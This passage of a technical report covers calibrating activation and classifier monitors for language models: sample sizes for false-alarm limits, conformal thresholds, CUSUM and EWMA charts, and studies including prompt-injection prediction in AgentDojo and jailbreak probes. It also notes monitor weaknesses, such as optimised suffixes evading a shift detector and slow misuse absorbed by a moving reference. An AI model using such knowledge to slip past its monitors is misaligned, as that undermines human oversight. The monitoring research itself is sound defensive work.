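independent ones. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives an example in which 18,000 observations with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 2,000 independent ones.

This formula is too optimistic for activations because tokens in the same response stay correlated however far apart they are. If all tokens in a response share 10% of the variance of a score and the rest is independent, the average over N tokens has a variance of 0.1 + 0.9/N times that of a single token. The average over even a very long response is therefore no more precise than the average of 10 independent tokens. An operator with 200 responses of 500 tokens each has 100,000 tokens, but should treat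 them as 200 units at most when setting a limit for responses. If several responses come from the same user or prompt template, the effective number of units is smaller still.

### Quantiles from held-out examples

To set an *empirical limit*, the operator computes the statistic for a set of negative examples, sorts the values and picks a high one. The operator does not have to assume that the statistic follows any particular distribution.

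The operator should split the data into three parts: one to fit the PLS projection, one to estimate the mean and covariance for T², and one to set the limits. The limits need separate data because both monitoring statistics tend to be smaller on examples used in the fit. The operator must finalize the layer, pooling method and number of components before setting the limits.

Empirical limits can be imprecise when they are set from few examples. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* illustrates the method with 144 ferry voyages, using 104 to fit the model and 40 to set the limits. If an operator sets a limit at the highest of 40 values, the true false-positive rate averages 1/41, or 2.4%, but has a 5% chance of exceeding 7.2%.

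### How many negative examples are enough?

The number of examples required follows from a short calculation. Suppose the operator scores m independent negative units and sets the limit at the highest score. Let q be the value that a new negative unit exceeds with probability α, the target false-positive rate. The limit is too low only if it falls below q, which requires all m units to score below q. The probability of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it at or below δ, the operator needs

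m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 5% false-positive rate requires at least 59 negative units, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. A 1% rate requires at least 299.

A limit at the highest of 59 scores is very cautious. Its false-positive rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%, so the monitor misses some cases that a limit closer to the 5% target would catch. With more units, the operator can use the r-th highest score instead. This falls below q only if fewer than r of the m units exceed q, so the operator chooses the largest r for which

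P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ.

With 1,000 negative units and a 5% target, r is 39, and the false-positive rate averages 3.9%. A larger reference set allows a lower limit with the same confidence, and lowering the limit never reduces detection.

The calculation also works when scores are tied, if the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the limit. But the units must be independent and come from the same distribution as the negative cases in deployment. The 95% confidence applies to each limit separately, so an operator who sets a new limit every week for a year could expect two or three of the 52 to miss the target.

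### Conformal limits

*Conformal* methods need fewer examples but guarantee less. Given n negative reference scores, the conformal p-value of a new score s is

p = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm when p ≤ α. A new negative case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the probability that it raises an alarm is at most α. This holds whenever the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable.

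This guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets the operator could have collected, so the set actually collected may give a higher false-positive rate. With 99 reference units and a 1% target, the limit is the highest reference score. The false-positive rate averages 1%, but 37% of reference sets would give a rate above 1%, and 14% a rate above 2%. The table compares the smallest reference set for each type of guarantee.

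| Target false-positive rate | Average guarantee | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal limits on three phishing and spam email classifiers, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. They compared limits set from 2,000 legitimate emails with thresholds chosen in the usual way on a validation set.

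| Classifier | False positives, ordinary | False positives, conformal | Detection, ordinary | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two prompted models gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so many emails were tied, and moving the threshold by one step could change the false-positive rate a lot. Claude's 4.0% false-positive rate is too far above the target to plausibly be chance, given 1,705 legitimate validation emails. The threshold probably landed on a common score, and the rule flagged every email with that score. An activation monitor is more like BERT, which gave 1,176 different scores and was little affected by the choice of method.

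Bista and colleagues also reduced the calibration set for BERT. With 100 emails, the false-positive rate still averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points, so some of those limits gave false-positive rates above the target. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

### The alarm unit and repeated chances

A false-positive rate means little until the operator decides what counts as one case. If an agent makes ten tool calls during a task and the monitor checks each of them, a harmless task has ten chances to raise a false alarm. With a rate of p per check and n independent checks, the rate per task is

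1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over 5 checks, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per tool call would therefore interrupt about two in five harmless ten-call tasks.

In practice, checks on the same task are seldom independent. Gao points out that if we assume nothing about how they depend on one another, the false alarm rate per task can be anywhere from p to np (or 100%, if np is larger). The rate is p if the checks always raise alarms together, and np if no two ever do. For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. More data on individual checks cannot narrow this range, because the rate per task depends on how the checks in one task vary together.

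The limit can be set from the highest score in each harmless reference task. Each task then provides one value, which already reflects any correlation between its checks. This is simpler and more accurate than setting a stricter limit for each check, where a 5% false alarm rate over ten independent checks would require a rate of 0.51% for each. The 59-unit minimum applies to tasks, however many checks they contain.

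Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used this approach to monitor text as a model produces it. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety signal crosses a fixed threshold, and they count a false alarm if this happens at any point in a safe sequence. They compared two ways to choose the threshold. *Conformal risk control* picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

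(number of safe calibration sequences flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of safe calibration sequences and ε is the budget. With 99 sequences and a 5% budget, the threshold may flag at most four. The other method calculates an upper confidence bound on the true false-alarm rate and requires that bound to stay within the budget. Like the 59-unit rule, it controls the rate for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, and it typically needs more data.

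The signals came from separate classifiers, one that scored the steps of mathematical solutions and others that scored conversations and single responses for harmful content. Both methods kept false alarms within their guaranteed limits. They detected nearly all unsafe sequences when the classifier had been trained for the task, but less than 80% for conversations scored by Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. On mathematics, a rival method that accumulates evidence over steps detected more errors in some cases but detected them later.

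Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that takes almost no compute, the lowest token probability in each step of a solution. With false alarms limited to 30%, it detected about half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the separate classifier. They did not test activation probes, but the procedure works for any fixed score. They also mention that a single threshold ignores any upward or downward trend in the signal over a sequence.

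*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies the same idea to activations in models that control robots. The method sets a conformal limit from the highest probe score in each successful calibration episode. Some of the methods compared in the paper use a limit that changes during the episode, following the average score at each point. A separate rule tests each threshold against requirements for both false alarms and missed failures, and sets no threshold if none passes.

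### Running several charts together

If the charts for the behaviour score, T² and the residual statistic each have a 1% false-positive rate, the probability that at least one of them gives a false alarm is between 1% and 3%. It would be 2.97% if their false alarms were independent.

A common remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate among the charts. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* assigns half of the overall rate to T² and half to the residual statistic. With three charts and an overall rate of 1%, each chart gets one third of 1%. To certify that rate on one chart with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 898 negative units, compared with 299 for a rate of 1%. For 95% confidence that all three limits hold at once, the 5% chance of error must also be split three ways, which raises the minimum to 1,227.

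Combining the charts into a single statistic avoids this problem. The operator first uses separate data to find each statistic's median and 99th percentile among negative cases. The monitor then rescales each new value so that the median becomes 0 and the 99th percentile becomes 1, and takes the highest of the three results. A single limit on this maximum again needs only 299 units for a 1% rate. The operator can still see which chart caused an alarm.

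Separate false-alarm budgets make sense when the charts lead to different actions. If a high behaviour score blocks a response but a high T² only queues it for review, the operator may accept more false alarms from the T² chart.

### When the reference set does not match deployment

All these guarantees assume that harmless cases in deployment resemble those in the reference set. Bista and colleagues tested limits on emails from a different collection than the one used to set them. With limits set on legitimate Enron emails and a 1% target, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, compared with 1.1% when the limits were also set on SpamAssassin emails. With limits set on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, GPT-4o flagged 1.7%. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions.

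If a threshold has a false-positive rate of α on the data used to set it, its rate on new traffic is at most α + ε, where ε is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A distance of 0.05 could raise a 1% false-positive rate to 6%, in the worst case where all of the shifted probability moves from below the threshold to above it.

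A reference set for a language model can differ from deployment data. Researchers may have written the prompts themselves, or collected them before users adopted a new feature. An update to the model can also make the reference set outdated. Collecting more examples from the old distribution doesn't fix any of these problems, because it only makes the limit more precise for the wrong population. The operator needs recent harmless traffic with the same mix of languages, lengths and tasks as the cases the monitor will be applied to.

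Selecting harmless traffic can introduce bias. If the operator keeps only cases that the current monitor did not flag, the reference set will lack the highest harmless scores and the new limit will be too low. The operator can avoid this by taking a random sample of all traffic and having people check the labels.

### How many alarms are true?

Even an accurate false-positive rate does not tell the operator how many alarms will be genuine. That also depends on the *prevalence*, the share of all cases in which the behaviour is present. If the prevalence is π, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

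πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 0.1% of responses show the behaviour, the monitor detects 70% of these, and its false-positive rate is 1%. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 show the behaviour, and 70 of them raise an alarm. The other 99,900 responses raise 999 false alarms, so only 70 of the 1,069 alarms, or about 6.5%, are true. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, nearly 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be true.

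A higher detection rate would barely change the share of alarms that are true. If the monitor caught all 100 cases, the share would be 9.1%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% without losing any detections would raise it to 41%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.07%, and certifying that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 4,300 independent negative units.

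Bista and colleagues did a similar calculation for BERT, assuming that 2% of emails were malicious or unwanted. Their conformal limit reduced the number of false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised the share of alarms that were true from 71% to 78%. The false-positive rate fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

A second check can make a monitor with many false alarms useful. Suppose a stronger model reviews all 1,069 alarms and confirms 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. This leaves 63 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so 56% are true. The stronger model reads about 1% of the traffic. Its error rates must be measured on cases that the first monitor flagged, because these are likely to be harder than average.

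When the behaviour is rare, an operator can also use the total alarm rate to check the limit. If 3% of responses raise an alarm and no more than 0.1% can show the behaviour, the false-positive rate must be at least 2.9%. An operator with a 1% target would know, without labelling any responses, that the limit produces too many false alarms.

### Gao's audit of four monitoring tasks

Gao applied many of these rules to activation probes in four settings. The study directly tests how well probes work once an operator has to commit to a threshold, although its monitors were not based on PLS.

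- *High-stakes inputs.* The monitor classifies a prompt before the model responds, using the high-stakes benchmark by McKenzie and colleagues.
- *Refusals.* The monitor predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request before it writes the first token.
- *AgentDojo.* The monitor predicts whether an agent, here based on Qwen2.5 7B, will follow a planted instruction.
- *ST-WebAgentBench.* The monitor predicts whether a web agent will fail a task in SuiteCRM, a customer-management program.

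In each setting, Gao compared monitors that used visible information (such as the text), activations, or both. Gao set the thresholds on separate negative units, with 95% confidence and false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, before applying them to the test data. In AgentDojo, a unit was a task that the agent attempted ten times, and the monitor used the highest score among the harmless attempts.

The table shows how often the monitors detected positive cases, with the false-positive rate on the test data in brackets.

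| Monitor | Negative units for calibration | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, combined | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals, combined | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 100 | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo, combined | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 100 | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
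| ST-WebAgentBench, activation | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The AUROC of 0.922 is for individual attempts, while the other AgentDojo figures are for whole tasks.

The high-stakes result is better than "64% detection at a 5% false-positive rate" suggests, because the actual false-positive rate was 0.7%. With only 69 negative units, the threshold had to be set at the highest score to certify a 5% rate. More calibration data would have allowed a lower threshold, and detection rises when the threshold falls, as the 10% column shows. The refusal monitor had 372 units and its threshold was the twelfth highest score, so lack of data explains less of its missed detections.

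At the 5% budget, adding activations to the visible information raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs and by 11 points for refusals. The refusal test included 207 requests that were also in the official training data. On the other 762, the combined monitor still detected 71% of refusals at the same budget.

On AgentDojo, all three main monitors exceeded the 10% false-alarm budget, with rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. The last-token monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 tasks. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. The two sets of tasks therefore almost certainly differed in some way that affected the monitor, although the agent, the probe and the threshold had not changed.

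The alarms were also unevenly distributed across tasks. At the 5% budget, all the correct detections came from tasks involving Slack, the workplace messaging service. The monitor that used only visible information had a false-positive rate of 2.7% over all tasks but 14.3% on the Slack tasks. Even when a limit meets its overall budget, most of the false alarms can fall on one group of users.

The choice of alarm unit also affected the results. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each AgentDojo task, the visible-information monitor detected 36% of positive cases at the 5% budget, compared with 5% for ten attempts, but the first attempts included only 14 positive cases. When Gao repeated this analysis for each of the ten attempts separately, only four had enough negative calibration units to set a 5% threshold.

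ST-WebAgentBench had 23 negative units, fewer than the 29 required for a 10% false-alarm budget or the 59 required for 5%. Gao set no threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms, and reporting a false-positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

Another experiment suggests that operators should not choose probes by AUROC alone. Gao refitted the refusal probe specifically for false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-positive budget its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, Gao had already seen the test results before refitting the probe, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced the detection rate from 72% to 57%.

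None of the monitors met Gao's full standard for a valid alarm, which included detecting at least 80% of positive cases at both budgets. The 80% figure was the project's own choice, and a monitor that detects 64% may still be useful if it takes little compute and another check follows it.

The study has other limits, most of which Gao states. The high-stakes and refusal analyses were retrospective, because results on those benchmarks were already known. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench analyses were planned in advance, but AgentDojo fell two positive test cases short of its minimum sample size, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 negative test units instead of the required 29. Both used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack. Gao did not test the monitor against attackers who adapt to it or measure the burden of reviewing alarms and blocking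 harmless actions. The four settings are also not a random sample of monitoring tasks, so they cannot be used to estimate how often activation monitors fail in general.

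## How can evidence be accumulated over tokens, turns and traffic?

A limit on individual scores can miss a behaviour that raises every score a little. For example, ten consecutive responses could all score somewhat above the average for harmless responses without crossing the limit, even though such a run would be very unlikely by chance. Control charts with memory combine each new score with the earlier ones, so small deviations in the same direction add up.

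### CUSUM and EWMA charts

Both charts start from standardised scores, z = (behaviour score − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the behaviour score in the reference set.

The *cumulative sum* chart (CUSUM) starts at C₀ = 0 and follows the recursion

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k).

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the scores, subtracting an allowance k from each and resetting the sum to zero if it turns negative. It raises an alarm when the sum, Cᵢ, exceeds a limit h. Harmless scores average zero, so the allowance usually keeps the sum near zero. If the mean score rises above k, the sum starts to climb.

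To detect a shift of δ standard deviations, the usual choice is k = δ/2, which Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, links to a classical test that weighs two hypotheses as data arrive. If scores are normal with variance 1, and their mean is either 0 or δ, the log-likelihood ratio for one score is

δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

A CUSUM with k = δ/2 therefore adds up the evidence for a shift, and restarts whenever the total falls below zero.

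The *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) is a running average that gives recent scores more weight:

Eᵢ = λzᵢ + (1 − λ)Eᵢ₋₁.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit Roberts with introducing the EWMA chart in 1959. According to JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026), the average, E, starts at the target value, which is zero for standardised scores. If the scores are independent, the variance of E settles at λ/(2 − λ). With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 1/3, so a three-sigma limit is 1.

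The table follows both charts through ten responses in one conversation, with k = 0.5, h = 5 and λ = 0.2.

| Response | z | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 1.09 |

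The highest score is 1.9, so none of the scores reaches even the 1% limit of 2.33 for a single normal score, but both charts cross their limits at the tenth response. The CUSUM was last at zero after the third response, which suggests that a reviewer should start reading at the fourth.

The multivariate EWMA applies the same averaging to the vector of component scores t, and then computes T² from the average:

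aᵢ = λtᵢ + (1 − λ)aᵢ₋₁, T²ᵢ = [(2 − λ)/λ] (aᵢ − μ)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (aᵢ − μ).

Here μ and Λ are the reference mean and covariance, a₀ = μ, and the factor (2 − λ)/λ corrects for the smaller variance of an average. Suppose two uncorrelated component scores both stay 1.5 standard deviations above their means. The ordinary T² is 4.5 at every observation, below the 1% limit of 9.21. With λ = 0.2, the multivariate EWMA statistic is 1.6, then 5.2, then 9.6, so it crosses that limit at the third observation. If the departures alternated in sign instead, the ordinary T² would still be 4.5, but the averaged vector would stay close to μ.

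### Average run length

SAS defines the *average run length* as the expected number of observations before a chart signals. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a shift. On a three-sigma chart, a normally distributed observation falls outside each limit with probability 0.00135. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* therefore gives an average of about 370 observations between false alarms, or 1/(2 × 0.00135).

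JMP compares this chart with a CUSUM that uses k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Shift in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, also gives 465 observations between false alarms for these CUSUM settings. The figures for both charts include alarms for high and low scores. A monitor that raises alarms only for high scores goes about twice as long between false alarms, roughly 740 observations for the three-sigma chart and 930 for the CUSUM.

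A CUSUM is slower than a three-sigma chart to detect large shifts. For a shift of three standard deviations, the three-sigma chart signals after 2 observations on average and the CUSUM after about 2.6. A single response with a score of 5 would raise the CUSUM from zero to 4.5, which is too low to trigger an alarm. An operator who wants to catch a single flagrant response as well as a slow drift should run both charts.

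Run lengths also vary widely around their average. A three-sigma chart with an average run length of 370 observations has a 24% chance of a false alarm within the first 100. Because conversations and responses end, the share of harmless ones that ever raise an alarm is a more useful measure for them than the average run length.

### Tokens, turns and requests

The recursions are the same whatever the operator treats as one observation, but the alarms mean different things.

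| Scale | One observation | Chart restarts | What an alarm suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a response | Score of one token | With each response | A suspect response |
| Turns in a conversation | Score of one response | With each conversation | A conversation drifting towards the behaviour |
| Requests across a service | Score of one request, or an hourly average | After an investigation | A changed user population or a changed model |

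When an alarm comes from tokens or turns, someone can read the text that triggered it, and an operator might stop the response or send the conversation to a reviewer. An alarm over all traffic is not caused by a single response, so it gives no reason to block the most recent request.

The settings also have to change with the scale. A service with a million requests a day would get more than 2,000 false alarms a day from the standard CUSUM if it treated every request as an observation. With hourly averages, it would get one about every 19 days, provided the averages had no daily or weekly cycle.

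Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe three changes that can affect a deployed model. They discuss clinical prediction models and exclude language models, but the distinctions carry over:

- In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while their relationship to the label stays the same. A service might gain many users who write in another language.
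- In *label shift*, the behaviour becomes more or less common, while cases with and without it look as they did before. More users might start to seek help with cyberattacks.
- In *concept drift*, the same inputs go with different labels, for example because the operator has changed the definition of misuse.

A chart of behaviour scores cannot separate covariate shift from label shift, and it may show no change under concept drift. In the earlier worked example, the average positive case scored about 1.4 standard deviations above the average negative case. If the behaviour rose from 0.1% to 1% of requests, the overall mean would rise by only 0.012 standard deviations. A new group of harmless users who made up 10% of traffic and scored 0.3 standard deviations above the rest would raise it by 0.03. Unless misuse becomes very common, most alarms from a chart of all traffic will therefore probably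 reflect changes in who is using the service and for what.

Dolin and colleagues recommend separate tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. The performance test checks whether a measure such as accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, and it requires new labels. For an activation monitor, a traffic alarm is a good reason to label a fresh random sample and measure the false-positive and detection rates again. The same check is warranted after a deliberate model update, even without an alarm.

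### Moving averages in token probes

A probe that keeps an exponential moving average of its token scores s updates it as

aₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)aₜ₋₁,

which is the EWMA recursion with α in place of λ. If the probe raises an alarm the first time aₜ crosses a threshold, it is a one-sided EWMA chart that restarts with each response.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), fits linear probes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best of the loss functions it compares combined smoothing of the probe's raw scores (*logit smoothing*) with a softmax weighting of the token losses. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probes were competitive with fine-tuned classifiers when each monitor refused 0.1% of requests in WildChat, a collection of user conversations.

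Smoothing can also mean a plain average over a fixed window, like the 40-token rolling mean that McKenzie and colleagues tested. This is similar to an EWMA but doesn't follow the same recursion. If tokens were independent, an average over M tokens would have the same variance as an EWMA with λ = 2/(M + 1), or about 0.05 for 40 tokens. That EWMA still gives 14% of its weight to tokens before the most recent 40, which the rolling mean ignores.

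The best λ depends on how long the harmful passage is. Suppose the passage raises every token score by one standard deviation. After 10 tokens, an EWMA with λ = 0.2 is 2.7 of its own standard deviations above normal, and one with λ = 0.05 is 2.5 above. After 60 tokens, the figures are 3.0 and 6.0. A small λ is therefore better for long passages, while detecting a short phrase requires a larger λ or a separate limit on single tokens.

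### Correlated scores

Published run lengths for EWMA charts assume independent observations from one distribution, usually normal, as SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* notes. Token scores are strongly dependent, and charts with memory suffer more from this than single-value charts do. If each score has a correlation of ρ with the one before it and the correlation fades geometrically, the share of single scores above a limit stays the same. The variance of an EWMA, however, grows by a factor of

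[1 + ρ(1 − λ)] / [1 − ρ(1 − λ)].

With autocorrelation ρ = 0.5 between successive token scores and an EWMA smoothing weight λ = 0.2, the variance of the EWMA is 2.33 times what it would be if the scores were independent. About 2.5% of harmless points then exceed the upper three-sigma limit, instead of 0.135%. For a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the same autocorrelation reduces the average run length before a false alarm from 930 tokens to roughly a few dozen.

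Differences between responses can also cause false alarms, because all the tokens in a response share its topic and style. If a harmless subject raises every token score by half a standard deviation, the JMP figures imply a CUSUM alarm after about 38 tokens, even if the scores are otherwise independent. If differences between responses made up 10% of the score variance, about 6% of harmless responses would have their scores raised by at least that much.

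The most direct remedy is *block calibration*, which extends the earlier method for tasks with several checks. The operator runs the chart over whole harmless responses or conversations, about as long as those in deployment, records the chart's highest value in each, and sets h from those values.

Another remedy is to fit a time-series model that predicts each score from the previous ones, and to chart the prediction errors. The errors are nearly independent if the model fits, but they respond less to a lasting shift because, after the first shifted score, the model predicts part of the shift from the scores that have already risen. With ρ = 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the scores becomes a lasting shift of 0.58 standard deviations in the errors.

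Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart*, compared this method with charting the original measurements and correcting the covariance matrix for the correlation over time. The corrected chart consistently performed better. Its statistic is the average of n successive observations, whose covariance is

(1/n²) Σ (n − |k|) Γ(k),

where Γ(k) is the covariance between observations k steps apart and the sum runs from −(n − 1) to n − 1. For a single token score with variance 1 and ρ = 0.5, a 20-token average has a variance of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for independent tokens. The comparison assumed normal data and known model parameters, so it may flatter both methods for a monitor that has to estimate everything.

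Bootstrapping estimates a control limit by resampling the reference data many times. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2026) developed a version for a multivariate EWMA that tracks gradients of a fitted prediction model. An outer loop resamples the training data and refits the model, and an inner loop simulates future observations. The operator can then use all the data for fitting instead of holding some back to set the limit. A plain nested bootstrap underestimates how much the statistic varies, so they added a correction.

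The procedure assumes independent observations, so resampling single tokens would not account for the correlation between them. An operator would have to resample whole responses or conversations, which preserves the dependence within each one.

### Shift detection for safety classifiers

Three studies from 2026 tested sequential detectors on language models or their safety classifiers. None ran a CUSUM or EWMA on a language model's activations, so their results are only indirect evidence for this design.

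Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the output scores of four safety classifiers. The main detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). Each test stream switched from 500 harmless prompts to 300 mostly harmful ones, a change so abrupt and complete that it is easy to detect. The detector raised an alarm in all 800 test runs, but 106 runs did not count as valid detections because the alarm came before the switch or the detector also raised one on a matching harmless stream. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch.

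A separate simulation mixed a small share of shifted scores into longer streams. A share counted as detectable if at least 80% of the streams triggered an alarm.

| Detector | Smallest detectable share | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, 100 scores | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts | 8% |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts | 6% |
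| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts | 4% |

The KS detector found only 55% of the streams with a 12% share. Both charts with memory detected a 4% share, the lowest tested, so the minimum they can detect may be lower.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless streams that ever raise an alarm. For streams of 5,000 prompts, the 5% target would correspond to an average run length of nearly 100,000, far stricter than the textbook 465. Leong set the limits using 50 harmless streams, fewer than the 59 needed to certify 5% with 95% confidence. The simulation also drew its shifted scores from a clipped normal distribution and started every detector at the moment of the shift, so no detector ran through a long harmless period first. It used 20 shifted streams for each share.

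When Leong made the harmless traffic more varied by mixing general prompts with code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, the KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limits again on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The CUSUM's false-alarm rate approached 100% in one run, but rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not reconcile the two results and does not claim that the CUSUM is robust to mixed traffic.

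For changing traffic, Leong recommends moving the reference window forward in time and sampling at session boundaries to reduce dependence. A moving reference is risky for misuse monitoring because a slow enough increase in misuse would become part of the reference.

Accumulating evidence also fails if an attack makes every score look harmless. In another test, 22 harmful prompts carried suffixes optimised to lower the score from one classifier, DeBERTa. The KS detector applied to DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

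Only one detector in the study used internal representations. It computed the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which measures how much two sets of vectors differ in distribution, on activations from the safety classifiers' second-to-last layer. It detected all 120 shifted streams with the first full window of 100 prompts. Its false-alarm rates, measured on 30 harmless windows per classifier, ranged from 0% to 10%. The activations did not come from a model whose responses the classifiers were monitoring, and each test used a single window without accumulating evidence.

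### A CUSUM for reasoning

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*, monitored a 1.5-billion-parameter model while it solved mathematics problems. Their monitor used the output probabilities and the generated tokens. It scored overlapping 64-token windows for uncertainty, repetition and sudden changes in confidence, then compared each score with reference windows at a similar position in the solution. This comparison gives a tail probability q, which the monitor converts into a factor e that is large when q is small. The chart is

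Sⱼ = max(0, Sⱼ₋₁) + log eⱼ.

A window with q = 0.01 adds 1.69 and one with q = 0.5 subtracts 0.58. The alarm limit was 11.43, so seven windows in a row with q = 0.01 would cross it. After an alarm, the system returned to an earlier point in the solution and regenerated the rest with different sampling settings.

Ettifouri and colleagues call the method "CUSUM-shaped" because they cannot prove a false-alarm guarantee for dependent windows. If each window were drawn independently from the reference windows, a limit of 11.43 would give a false alarm in at most about 0.15% of solutions of average length. In the calibration data, the rate was 4.8% (3 of 62 healthy solutions). On Omni-MATH, a harder benchmark, a similar rate required a limit of 47.69.

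On the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4% with the monitor (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points), and the model generated 5% more tokens. Intervening at random points gave 54.6%, although the random policy intervened less often. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was 16.6% with the monitor and 16.7% without it. In an exploratory test on MATH-500, removing the reset to zero left accuracy unchanged, so the evidence for the CUSUM form itself is weak.

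### Drift within conversations

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether detectors could warn of failure in 100-turn conversations. The models had to track something that changed every turn, such as stock in several warehouses. The detectors used measures of answer quality, including accuracy, logical coherence and the similarity of repeated answers.

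The models answered about 60% of questions correctly over the first five turns, but only about 10% from turn 21 onwards, even when the questions did not get harder. The chart therefore had no stable period from which to estimate normal behaviour. Other measures barely reflected the failure. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity in wording between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell. The rate at which the answers themselves agreed fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and after most of the loss in accuracy.

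Şenol then replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy stayed high, and the only changes left to detect were planned changes in difficulty. Detection rules developed on GPT-4o-mini mostly failed on two other models. A CUSUM on average accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule based on coherence detected 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without a change.

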